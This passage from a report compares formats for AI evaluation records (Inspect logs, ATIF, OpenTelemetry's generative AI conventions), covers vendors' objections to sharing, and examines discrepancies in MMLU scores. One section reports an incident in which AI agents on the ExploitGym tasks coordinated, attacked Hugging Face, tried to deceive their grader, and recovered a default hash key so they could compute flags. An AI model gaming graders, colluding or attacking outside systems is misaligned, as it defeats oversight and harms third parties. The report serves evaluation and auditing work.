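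Scout's database and Docent's sample code both centre on messages, and neither requires the full Inspect log. Messages are relatively easy to share because most systems already represent them similarly, with a role, some text and any tool calls. Scores, events and reference answers still have to be handled individually.

### A shared format for agent transcripts

The *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* comes from the developers of Harbor, a program that runs agents on tasks inside sandboxes. It describes a JSON file that names the agent, its version and its model, then lists the steps of the run in order. ATIF is narrower than Inspect's log and records only what happened during an agent's run.

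Each step has a number, a message and a `source`, which is `system`, `user` or `agent`. Agent steps can also contain tool calls and an observation, which holds the results of those calls. Every tool result includes the identifier of the call that produced it, so if an agent looks up two share prices at once, a reader can tell which price came from which search.

Other fields hold the model's written reasoning, token count and cost. Harbor's validator checks that step numbers run from 1 without gaps, that tool results refer to real calls, and that only agent steps use agent-only fields.

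Harbor's developers intend ATIF for training models as well as for debugging and display, so two early revisions added optional fields for token IDs, the numbers that represent pieces of text inside a model. A developer who trains a model on its own transcripts benefits from having the exact token sequence, because the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way.

Harbor lists six agents whose runs it records in ATIF, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. At least one of the six, the coding agent OpenHands, writes its own event files, which Harbor converts to ATIF after the run. OpenHands reports tokens as running totals, so Harbor has to subtract each total from the next to get the count for each step. For example, totals of 600 and 1,120 become 600 tokens for the first step and 520 for the second.

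Harbor therefore differs from Every Eval Ever more in timing and access than in method. Harbor starts the agent, has access to its version information and converts its files as soon as the agent finishes. Every Eval Ever often has to work with files that other people produced months earlier.

Developers outside Harbor have also adopted ATIF. The Go programming language project has a package for reading it, and an independent developer maintains another, which PyPI's *atif* page describes as unofficial.

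Two versions of NVIDIA's ATIF exporter show how valid files can still differ. The earlier version, documented in Docs.rs' *nemo-flow 0.2.0*, puts tool results in `system` steps and creates a `user` step from the messages in each request to the model. The later version, described in NVIDIA's *Module atif*, attaches tool results to the agent's step and creates a `user` step only when the user has written something new.

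Suppose a user asks one question and the agent calls the model three times to answer it. The earlier exporter would apparently write three `user` steps, and the later one would write one. A program that counts user turns would get different totals for the same run, even though both files are valid ATIF.

### What researchers have done with Harbor and ATIF

Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, used ATIF to apply one set of scores to several agents. They studied skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load when a task calls for them. The researchers, who work at NVIDIA, ran each task with and without a skill and measured the difference, which they call Skill Lift:

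Lift = average over all metrics of (score with the skill − score without it)

Two of the six metrics depend on the order and content of tool calls. One checks, for example, whether the agent opened the skill's instructions before running its script. An ATIF transcript from any agent can provide this information, which a final score lacks.

Kevin and colleagues compared 947 pairs of runs with four scaffolds. On average, the combined score rose from 0.533 without a skill to 0.746 with one. The score for using the skill properly rose by 0.326, while the accuracy of the final answer rose by 0.143. Part of the 0.326 gain may come from the test's design, since agents in the runs without a skill had no instructions to open.

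The paired design also limits the harm from uneven recording. If one scaffold's transcripts leave out some tool calls, the omission affects runs with and without the skill, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference. Comparing two scaffolds' scores directly would not cancel it out. This matters because some transcripts are partly guesswork. Cursor's command-line agent writes only plain text, so Kevin and colleagues used a set of rules to reconstruct its steps in ATIF.

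ATIF has no field for a score, so the study kept scores and transcripts separately. It had 2,077 rows of scores but only 2,022 transcripts; the other 55 were missing or could not be reconstructed. Readers could see the scores for those 55 runs, about 2.6% of the total, but not what led to them.

A transcript also doesn't include the files an agent leaves behind. In a separate test with a single pair of runs, Kevin and colleagues gave an agent a skill for publishing transcripts safely and planted a fake password-like key in the data. The agent removed the key from the final file but left it in an intermediate one. The run still got full marks on both general accuracy metrics, and only a scorer that opened the intermediate file detected the key.

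Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used Harbor on a much larger scale in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with two scaffolds for each model and three attempts per task. This produced about 300,000 transcripts and cost more than $300,000. All four scaffolds in the study are on Harbor's list of agents that produce ATIF, so the transcripts are probably in that format.

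The main saving came from a shared format for tasks, not transcripts. Harbor needs one adapter for each of 80 benchmarks and one connection for each of 22 agents, which makes 102 pieces of software instead of 1,760.

Having all the runs in one place made a broad analysis of failures possible. Two people labelled 200 transcripts by type of failure, and a model then labelled 6,028 transcripts from 45 benchmarks. The two people agreed moderately to well (κ = 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model agreed less closely with the reference labels (κ = 0.51), so the results are more reliable for broad patterns than for individual runs.

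A common format did not guarantee meaningful scores. When reviewers examined the hardest tasks, they rejected about a third as broken. Some of the faults came from the adapters. In all four GAIA2 benchmark tasks that reached human review, the adapter never triggered the simulated events that the scorer was waiting for, so every run timed out regardless of what the agent did.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

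OpenTelemetry, which Drupal's developers considered before choosing Every Eval Ever, is already widely used to monitor web services and databases. Its basic record is a span, which describes one operation and has a name, a start time, an end time and a set of named values called attributes. Spans can contain other spans, so the span for an agent's run might contain one for each model call and each tool call. Together, these spans form a trace.

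The attributes for web and database requests don't cover what developers need to know about a model call. OpenTelemetry therefore formed a working group for generative AI in April 2024, according to Greptime (2026), a database vendor. The group first covered model calls and later added agents, tool calls, message content and evaluation results.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only two attributes for every model call, the type of operation and the provider. Other attributes cover the number of tokens and settings such as temperature. Separate attributes record the model that the application requested, such as `gpt-4`, and the model that answered, such as `gpt-4-0613`.

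The text itself goes into `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages` and `gen_ai.output.messages`. A tool call gets its own span, with attributes for its arguments and result. All of these attributes are opt-in, so the software leaves them out unless a developer asks for them.

Content capture is off by default because content can be large and sensitive. Storing it may be expensive, break privacy rules or give engineers who monitor a service access to its users' conversations. An older version of the conventions, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required software that captured prompts to offer a way to turn capture off. The newer text recommends that software not capture them unless the developer opts in.

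A default trace is therefore of limited use for evaluation. It can show that an agent called a tool named `read_file` and how long the call took, but not which file the agent read or what the file contained. A tester could not use the trace to rescore the answer or replay the conversation.

The restriction matters less during testing than in a live service. The conventions suggest recording content directly on spans in pre-production environments, where most evaluations take place and the prompts usually come from the testers.

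For live services, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping content in separate storage and putting a reference to it on the span. The conventions don't yet define the reference's format (the relevant passage is marked "TODO"), so two companies that follow the advice may write references that only their own software can resolve.

### How OpenTelemetry records a score

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, an event for judgements about a model's output. An event is a record of something that happened at one moment. Software should attach this event to the span of the model call under evaluation where possible, and otherwise include the identifier of the model's response.

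The event must name the metric. It can also have a numerical score, a label such as "pass" or "incorrect", and an explanation. In the example from section 1, the evaluation of one abusive reply could look like this:

```json
{
  "event_name": "gen_ai.evaluation.result",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.evaluation.name": "abuse",
    "gen_ai.evaluation.score.value": 1.0,
    "gen_ai.evaluation.score.label": "fail",
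    "gen_ai.evaluation.explanation": "The reply insults the user.",
    "gen_ai.response.id": "chatcmpl-123"
  }
}
```

The label matters because the number has no fixed meaning. In OpenTelemetry's example, a score of 1 means "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. But the conventions let each implementation choose its own labels and only recommend that developers document them.

The event has no dedicated field for the person or model that gave the score, the scale, its direction, the dataset or the correct answer. Every Eval Ever has fields for most of these. A developer can add private attributes, but other programs won't be able to interpret them. Drupal's entries in `additional_details` have the same problem.

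### The present status of the conventions

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are unfinished and have recently moved to a separate repository. The last version of *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* before the move listed their status as "Development". OpenTelemetry (2026) created the new repository on 5 May 2026, and four days later Greptime still found version 1.41.0 on the main documentation site. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing access to models, reports that version 1.42.0 moved the definitions to the new repository.

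OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to the new repository and says the old page is no longer maintained. The move did not in itself rename anything. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* still lists the attributes under their existing names and marks each as moved.

The same page shows that earlier changes did affect names. `gen_ai.system` became `gen_ai.provider.name`, and `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` became `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. Some values changed too. The company xAI was `xai` under the old provider attribute and is `x_ai` under the new one, so a program that only renamed the attribute would still treat one company as two.

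Old and new names will coexist for some time. OpenTelemetry asked that existing software following version 1.36.0 or earlier keep its old names by default and offer the latest ones as an option. This prevents an update from breaking a company's dashboards, but anyone who combines traces from several sources has to recognize more than one version.

### One tool call in three formats

A single example helps show the differences. Suppose a tester asks an agent for the code in a file called `notes.txt`. The agent calls a tool to read the file, the tool returns "The code is 4471", and the agent answers correctly. The records below are hypothetical and leave out many fields.

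In an Inspect log, the call appears both in the list of messages and in the list of events. The event version looks roughly like this, inside the entry for the test item:

```json
{
  "id": 7,
  "epoch": 1,
  "target": "4471",
  "events": [
    {
      "event": "tool",
      "timestamp": "2026-10-01T10:30:02Z",
      "completed": "2026-10-01T10:30:03Z",
      "id": "call_1",
      "function": "read_file",
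      "arguments": { "path": "notes.txt" },
      "result": "The code is 4471"
    }
  ],
  "scores": { "includes": { "value": "C" } }
}
```

`C` means that the scorer judged the answer correct. In ATIF, the call and its result are part of one agent step:

```json
{
  "step_id": 2,
  "timestamp": "2026-10-01T10:30:02Z",
  "source": "agent",
  "message": "I will read the file.",
  "tool_calls": [
    {
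      "tool_call_id": "call_1",
      "function_name": "read_file",
      "arguments": { "path": "notes.txt" }
    }
  ],
  "observation": {
    "results": [
      { "source_call_id": "call_1", "content": "The code is 4471" }
    ]
  },
  "metrics": { "prompt_tokens": 520, "completion_tokens": 80 }
}
```

OpenTelemetry gives the tool call a span of its own. This is a simplified version with content capture turned on:

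```json
{
  "name": "execute_tool read_file",
  "kind": "INTERNAL",
  "start_time": "2026-10-01T10:30:02Z",
  "end_time": "2026-10-01T10:30:03Z",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "read_file",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_1",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": { "path": "notes.txt" },
    "gen_ai.tool.call.result": { "text": "The code is 4471" }
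  }
}
```

With the default settings, the last two attributes would be missing. The three formats compare as follows:

| Information | Inspect log | ATIF | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's name | yes | yes | yes |
| Arguments and result | yes | yes | only if the developer opts in |
| Duration of the tool call | yes | no dedicated field | yes |
| Tokens used by the model | yes | yes, for each step | yes, on the model call's span |
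| Correct answer | yes | no dedicated field | no dedicated field |
| Score | yes, with any edits | no dedicated field | in a separate event |

A program could easily convert the call from any of these formats to another, provided that the content is there, because all three have an identifier for the call, a name for the tool and structured arguments. Conversion would mostly lose information surrounding the call. Converting the Inspect record to ATIF would drop the correct answer and the score, unless the converter put them in ATIF's `extra` field. Converting in the other direction would leave the new log without a score, so someone would have to grade the answer again.

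Timing data can also be lost. ATIF gives each step one timestamp, and NVIDIA's exporter skips the event that marks the start of a tool call. The other two formats are better for finding out whether an agent was slow because of its model or its tools.

### Objections and replies

Adopting one tool's format makes other tools depend on that tool's developers. UK AISI recommends reading Inspect logs through its own Python library, because the files come in both text and binary versions and may be in remote storage. In practice, the library is part of the format. When Inspect's developers changed how it stores repeated messages, Scout had to change too.

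One reply is that a translation layer has the same dependence, since Every Eval Ever's converter also opens logs with Inspect's library. Programs in other languages can avoid the Python library by using a command that prints any Inspect log as plain JSON. The dependence is also weaker once several groups have written their own software for a format, as they have for ATIF. Section 8 covers who should control these formats.

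Unstable names are a more serious problem for OpenTelemetry than for the other two. Its conventions never left "Development" before the move, and TrueFoundry advises customers to check compatibility with "a moving unreleased schema". A laboratory that archives traces today may in a few years need a table of old and new names to read them.

ATIF has changed quickly as well. Harbor's documentation lists version 1.4 as current, NVIDIA's exporter follows 1.7 and the package on PyPI follows 1.8. Most of the early changes only added optional fields, which older software can usually ignore. Version 1.2, however, allowed observations in `system` steps, which a program written for version 1.1 might miss if it looks for tool results only in agent steps. Each ATIF file includes its version number, so programs can at least check for a mismatch.

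ATIF and OpenTelemetry lack scoring context, but Inspect does not. Keeping scores separate makes sense for ATIF because people may want to score the same transcript many times. Kevin and colleagues applied six metrics to each run and later added the security metric to existing transcripts. If they had kept only the original scores, they would have had to repeat the runs.

That reply works for researchers who have the transcripts, but not for someone who receives only a score from another organisation and needs to know which model graded the answers and on what scale. Kevin and colleagues themselves did not release their raw transcripts, because they contain internal server names and other company details. Outside readers have to rely on the published scores, and for interpreting those, a record like Every Eval Ever's is more useful than any transcript format.

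## The case for limited sharing: what commercial vendors object to

Commercial objections to sharing are mostly about who may read a record. Kevin and colleagues' decision to withhold their ATIF transcripts is typical. A format standard covers how a program writes the record, so a company could use a shared schema for every test it runs and publish none of the results.

Two groups of vendors have records to protect. AI developers hold test results for their own products, while companies that sell evaluation, red-teaming or monitoring tools mostly hold their customers' results. Developers have explained their position in print. No comparable statement from a tool company turned up, so claims about these companies' motives rest mainly on inference.

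### What developers have said

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), it says that outside assessments can build confidence in a developer's safety claims, but that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and should first show that they can protect confidential material.

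How much is necessary depends on the task. The Forum's descriptions of different assessments suggest the following needs:

| What the assessor does | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|
| Reruns the developer's test | exact prompts, scoring rules, a near-identical model |
| Reviews the test's design | test specifications, scoring rules, statistical methods |
| Reviews the safety argument | claims, evidence, thresholds for decisions |
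| Runs a different test | a representative model, perhaps existing documentation |

An instance-level record would supply much of what the first two tasks require. The Forum cites training data and model weights as examples of the intellectual property it wants to protect, and neither belongs in such a record. Its position is therefore compatible with sharing detailed evaluation results with assessors a developer trusts.

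The Forum also wants standards. It complains that assessments are hard to compare without them, and it calls for common ways to document and report results, along with "protocols for sharing findings while protecting commercially-sensitive and proprietary information".

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some information with one another. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement they signed in March 2025, which covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), threats to the models, and dangerous capabilities. The description gives no data format. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) refers to getting information to "the right sets of actors". Every Eval Ever's database, by contrast, is open to anyone.

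### The records OpenAI gave METR and Redwood

A detailed example of controlled sharing followed a security incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside inquiry. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

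OpenAI gave them two main sets of records. One was a copy of the agents' message board, with 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a collection of transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. The collection grew over three visits:

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, then about 285 | about 150,000, then 1.2 million | unknown |
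| 5–6 August | about 285 | 1.2 million | about 30% of activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | 1.2 million | just over 90% of activity on the board |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, got the figure of about 30%, and then supplied a broader set. In the final test, METR matched 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the collection.

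METR could make this check only because it had a second source, the board, to compare with the transcripts. An auditor who receives only selected transcripts cannot measure what was left out.

The transcripts also lacked a timestamp for each action, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. METR's investigators had to estimate them from moments when an agent saw a clock, for example after running the `date` command. In about 139,000 test cases, their median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Inspect, ATIF and OpenTelemetry all have fields for timestamps. If OpenAI had exported its transcripts to any of these formats with the timestamps filled in, METR would not have had to estimate them, even if the files had stayed inside OpenAI.

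Under the terms of the inquiry, the investigators could read more than they could publish. According to METR, OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether the cuts affected its conclusions. It wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions.

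METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others in curly brackets. OpenAI also redacted the size of some agents' budgets, some background on how the main model was trained and used, and METR's method for estimating how long certain interruptions lasted.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs investigators who can run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In this case, METR spoke to nine researchers in some depth and eventually had most of the relevant transcripts. It could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and the model's training was outside the agreed scope.

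METR calls the arrangement a strong precedent, but a reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its editing and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot check them against the transcripts.

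### Trade secrets in prompts, graders and system design

A developer may regard its instructions to a model, its grading rules or the design of its agents as trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum warns that exact replication may not be feasible where it would reveal "company-sensitive IP" or require infrastructure that a developer cannot share securely. The Forum does not specify which fields of a record this covers, but OpenAI's cuts to METR's report give a better idea. OpenAI mostly cut material about the resources, reasoning and training behind the agents' behaviour, but the account of what the agents did remained detailed.

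Users can also accidentally reveal a developer's design. *Claude Code Adapter*, a document from the open-source monitoring project Apache SkyWalking, describes how the project's software reads the transcripts that Anthropic's coding agent saves on a user's computer. In one user's history, 42 of 44 sessions contained a copy of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent sends to the model. Some copies also included full descriptions of the agent's tools. SkyWalking labels these entries by type so that a program can withhold them and still show the rest of the conversation.

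Redacting sensitive fields in this way keeps most of a record usable, but an empty field is ambiguous. In an Every Eval Ever record, a missing temperature may mean that the evaluator did not know it or that the developer refused to disclose it. A later user might reasonably try to find the value in the first case but not in the second. METR's report avoids this confusion with its brackets and its notes on what OpenAI removed. A schema could do the same with a short entry recording who withheld a value and why.

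Another reply is to let auditors see everything but publish only their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that many details are "legitimately confidential" and proposes giving outside auditors deep, secure access to them. It grades audits on four levels, from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. The public would then learn how thorough an audit was, but other tools would have no records to use.

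Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects the idea that trade secrets rule out such access. The institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash* reports her point that makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders can get access to those systems. Her comparison is a good argument for giving inspectors more than METR received, but a weaker one for having developers put the same records in a public database.

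### Test items that leak

If a developer publishes the questions in a private test, later models may learn the answers during training, and their scores would then partly measure memory. The Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessments does not raise this objection, but it applies to any test whose owner wants to reuse it.

The Hugging Face incident revealed a more direct danger, that an agent with internet access could exploit published logs during a test, without further training. METR found that the agents had read the ExploitGym paper to learn how a grader might check their work. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they wanted to deceive the grader. They attacked Hugging Face partly hoping to find other ExploitGym runs that would show how the grader worked.

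One remedy is to publish only a hash of each question, which still lets laboratories match their results. But anyone who guesses the question can compute the hash and confirm the guess. If the only unknown part of a prompt is a six-digit customer number, an ordinary computer can try all million possibilities in seconds. Every Eval Ever's hash also covers the reference answer, but a multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers to try.

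A keyed hash mixes in a secret value, the key, so that outsiders cannot test their guesses. This works only while the key stays secret. ExploitGym used a keyed hash to generate the strings, called flags, that agents had to capture. One agent guessed that the key was still set to its default value, and another confirmed this by comparing a flag computed with that key to a real one. The agents could then compute the answer to any of their tasks. Even when a key is well kept, only laboratories that share it can match their results.

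Delayed release is simpler. The owner publishes the questions once the test is no longer in use, and others can then check the old results in full. But by then, an error in the test may already have influenced a decision to release the model, and the developer may have since replaced it.

### What can be done without the prompts

The rerun of the garak prompt shows how much a redacted record can still support. Suppose the tester's 200 runs used ten wordings of the prompt, 20 times each, and a second model went through the same runs. The tester removes the prompts but keeps a keyed hash for each wording. The table gives the number of abusive replies out of 20, with shortened hashes:

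| Model | a1 | b7 | c4 | d9 | e2 | f5 | 08 | 13 | 66 | 90 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Second model | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The overall rates are 0.12 and 0.08. An analyst who had only the totals might treat Gemma's 200 runs as independent and calculate a standard error of

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200) = 0.023

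This is too optimistic, because two wordings account for 16 of the 24 failures. If the analyst treats the ten wordings as a sample of the many possible ones, the calculation uses the standard deviation of their ten failure rates, which is 0.162:

0.162 / √10 = 0.051

The hashes also improve the comparison between the models, whose rates differ by 0.04. If the analyst cannot match the wordings, the standard error of that difference is about 0.064, so the difference could easily be chance. Matching lets the analyst subtract one model's rate from the other's for each wording. This reduces the standard error to about 0.015, making the difference nearly three times its standard error.

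The analyst still cannot find out what wordings a1 and b7 have in common, or try them on a third model. Whether someone can grade the replies again depends on which other fields remain:

| Analysis | Prompts removed | Prompts and replies removed | Aggregate record only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | yes | yes | yes |
| Uncertainty across wordings | yes | yes | only if reported |
| Matched comparison of models | yes | yes | no |
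| Grading replies again by keyword | yes | no | no |
| Grading with a judge that needs the prompt | no | no | no |
| Finding a faulty question | rarely | no | no |
| Repeating the attack | no | no | no |

The middle column is often the safer choice for the tester. Models tend to repeat parts of a prompt in their replies, so a tester who deletes the prompt field but keeps the replies may still reveal much of the prompt. Hashes and scores are enough for statistical work, but not for checking whether the scores are right.

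### Attack inputs that others could misuse

A red-teaming record contains instructions for making a system fail, and some of them would still work after publication. The Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed documentation of a model's safeguards could help people get around them. The Forum is most concerned about biology, and its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) divides information from biological safety tests into what developers should publish, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private.

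This kind of tiered access works well with a shared format. One record can contain the score, the prompt and the full reply, with each field labeled by who may see it. A program then uses the labels to produce a public version and a restricted version. Both versions carry the same identifier, so a trusted expert can connect a public score to the restricted prompt behind it.

Developers have reasons to give red-teamers some of these records. The Forum suggests that testers receive documentation of known vulnerabilities so they don't waste time rediscovering them. Its members have also agreed to exchange information on jailbreaks.

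Deciding who counts as trusted is difficult. At a workshop in October 2024, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI noted that no clear framework establishes which outside evaluators are trustworthy, and in which fields, according to Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy. Without such a framework, each developer chooses its own experts. Independent researchers and small laboratories may then have access only to the public tier, however skilled they are.

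Restricting information also means fewer people can spot mistakes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that developers sometimes test models under severe time pressure, and that more detailed public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. It uses STREAM, a reporting checklist for such evaluations, whose designers consulted AI companies, governments and academics. Developers can probably publish much of what an expert needs to criticise a test, such as the number of questions, the grading method and the model's settings, without publishing the dangerous questions themselves.

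### Customers' personal data

Prompts from real users can contain names, medical details, passwords or confidential code. OpenTelemetry leaves out message content by default for reasons like this. The Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessments does not mention customers' personal data, perhaps because developers can run most safety tests with invented prompts. The issue matters more for monitoring tools, which record products in everyday use.

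According to Apache SkyWalking, the commercial agent Claude Code omits the user's prompts, the model's replies and the inputs to tools from its OpenTelemetry output by default. It always omits the model's reasoning, and it cuts long content at about 60 KB. The transcripts on the user's computer contain the prompts, replies, tool inputs and most tool results in full, but usually not the text of the reasoning. SkyWalking measured particular versions of the program, and its findings do not establish Anthropic's reasons for the defaults.

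A company that monitors its programmers through telemetry will see much less than the programmers can see themselves. To evaluate the agent's work, it has to turn on more data capture or collect the local files. It may also have to act quickly, because Claude Code deletes old transcripts. On the machine that SkyWalking studied, 330 of the 345 sessions in the prompt history no longer had a transcript. Deletion limits how long personal data stays on the computer, but it also destroys evidence that an investigator might want.

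Redaction can miss personal data in unexpected places. Claude Code stores each transcript in a folder named after the directory where the user was working. On a Mac, that name often includes the user's account name. A program that removed personal data from every message could still reveal who the user was if it kept the folder's name.

The safest remedy is to share only aggregate records, since a failure rate over thousands of conversations reveals little about any one person. However, almost none of the analyses in the table above can be done with aggregate records alone. A compromise is for the company to run another group's scorer on its own machines and send back only the scores. A shared transcript format makes this easier because the same scorer can run at several companies. But the scorer's author cannot read the conversations to find out why the scorer made a mistake.

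### Contracts and competition law

The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to sign confidentiality agreements. These agreements may prevent assessors from uploading results to a shared database, whatever the format. Companies that test models for paying customers probably face similar limits, although I found no statement from any of them.

In practice, vendors and assessors can respond to these objections by agreeing on which fields are publishable before the work begins. A contract could allow the assessor to publish the aggregate record immediately and the hashed item scores after the model's release. METR had a general right to describe its terms but negotiated most of the content afterwards. It submitted its last major revision on 19 August, received two further rounds of redactions and edits, and published on 26 August. A list of fields agreed in advance might have shortened the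 process, but nobody could have predicted everything the investigation would find.

No vendor statement raising competition law turned up either. The concern is still plausible, because many countries restrict exchanges of commercially sensitive information between rivals, and evaluation records can include the cost of each run and the names of unreleased models. Companies could send such records to an independent body that publishes combined figures after a delay. This would hide each company's costs, but buyers could no longer compare the costs of different products. The March 2025 agreement suggests that the Forum's members found at least some exchange of safety information acceptable.

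### Scores that travel without their context

Developers also worry that outsiders will misread their results. The Frontier Model Forum notes that models can be sensitive to small changes in a prompt, and that settings such as temperature can change results. It adds that replication often reveals such problems in the original tests. A score published without these details could therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

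Vendors object that outsiders misunderstand evaluation results without enough context. Every Eval Ever has fields for that context, but they answer the objection only if developers fill them in, and many are empty in public records. A developer that withholds its prompts and grading rules as trade secrets leaves out much of this context. It can reasonably protect those details, but doing so weakens its objection.

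### Companies that sell tools

Critics of commercial tools infer that vendors also limit sharing to keep customers from leaving. A company that has stored two years of results in a vendor's private format would have to convert them before switching to another product. A shared format reduces that work, so the vendor may have a financial reason not to support one. We found no vendor statement that gives this reason, so it should not count as one of the vendors' objections.

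The evidence is mixed. Meridian Labs' importers for LangSmith and Logfire show that customers can export at least some of their records from both services, but not whether those records are complete or whether bulk export costs extra. NVIDIA maintains garak as open-source software and has written an exporter for ATIF. Microsoft also maintains PyRIT as open-source software, and Victoria Westerhoff, who leads its AI red team, told the workshop described by Princeton CITP that she hoped companies would share more of what they learn, including red-teaming techniques. But both companies earn most of their money from other products, so their openness is weak evidence of how a firm whose only product is a monitoring service would behave.

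Claude Code's local files are also ambiguous evidence. Any program on the user's computer can read them without Anthropic's help, which makes it easier to move to another tool. But Apache SkyWalking had to work out much of the files' structure by measurement, and some parts changed between versions, so a converter is hard to maintain, whether or not Anthropic intended that.

A vendor concerned about confidentiality would limit what third parties can see but let customers download their own records in full. A vendor concerned about losing customers would instead make that download difficult, for example by leaving out scores, using an undocumented format or reserving bulk export for its most expensive plan. Comparing the main tools' export functions, prices and terms of service would help to show which concern explains vendors' restrictions.

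## Whether a converted score keeps its meaning

Supporters of conversion argue that scores from different sources can be compared if converters keep the context with each score. Batzner and colleagues want Every Eval Ever to include "the run-time context that determines whether two scores can be aggregated and compared". Sceptics reply that evaluators never recorded most of this context, so a converter cannot preserve it.

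Part of the disagreement comes from the word "comparable". It can mean that a reader can tell that two scores came from different procedures, or that an analyst can correct for the difference and put both scores on one scale. A label is often enough to reveal the difference, but correcting for it requires data, and some differences can't be corrected with any data from the original run.

### One model, two MMLU scores

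In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models, noticed that LLaMA 65B scored far lower on MMLU there than its developers had reported. This brought to light the conflict between the model's two scores, 63.7 and 48.8. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company tested several models with three MMLU programs: the code from the test's creators, HELM, and lm-eval-harness, which the leaderboard used.

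All three programs show the model five solved examples before each question. Their prompts differ slightly. For instance, lm-eval-harness left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. The programs differ more in how they determine the model's answer.

The original MMLU code compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest as its answer. HELM checks the next token the model generates. If a word such as "Zygote" is more probable than any of the letters, HELM marks the answer wrong, even if the correct letter was the most likely of the four. The January 2023 version of lm-eval-harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

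| Model | HELM | Creators' code | lm-eval-harness | Harness minus HELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 | −14.9 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 | −4.4 |
| LLaMA 7B | 33.9 | 35.1 | 34.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 | +7.7 |

A converter can't turn one set of scores into another by adding a constant, because the gap between them varies in size and even direction from model to model. The ranking can change too, as LLaMA 65B scores higher than Falcon-40B with HELM but lower with lm-eval-harness. Hugging Face didn't vary the prompt and the scoring method separately, so its figures don't show how much each contributed to the differences.

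More detailed logs would not have been enough either. If a log holds only the total probability of each whole answer, an analyst can't tell how likely the letter alone was, or whether the model would have produced some other word.

People explained the gap between reported and reproduced MMLU scores by reading open-source code and running the models again. In a forum thread, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one commenter complained that LLaMA's developers mentioned custom prompts without disclosing them. Another had run the test with HELM and got close to the published score. Volunteers later changed lm-eval-harness to match the code from MMLU's creators, so the harness's name alone no longer identifies the method. A record also needs the harness version, and Every Eval Ever has a field for it.

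The problem persists with newer models. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth read the answer letter from the first position after a chat template, where this model did not reliably put it, and gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between this method and letting the model write its answer was 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

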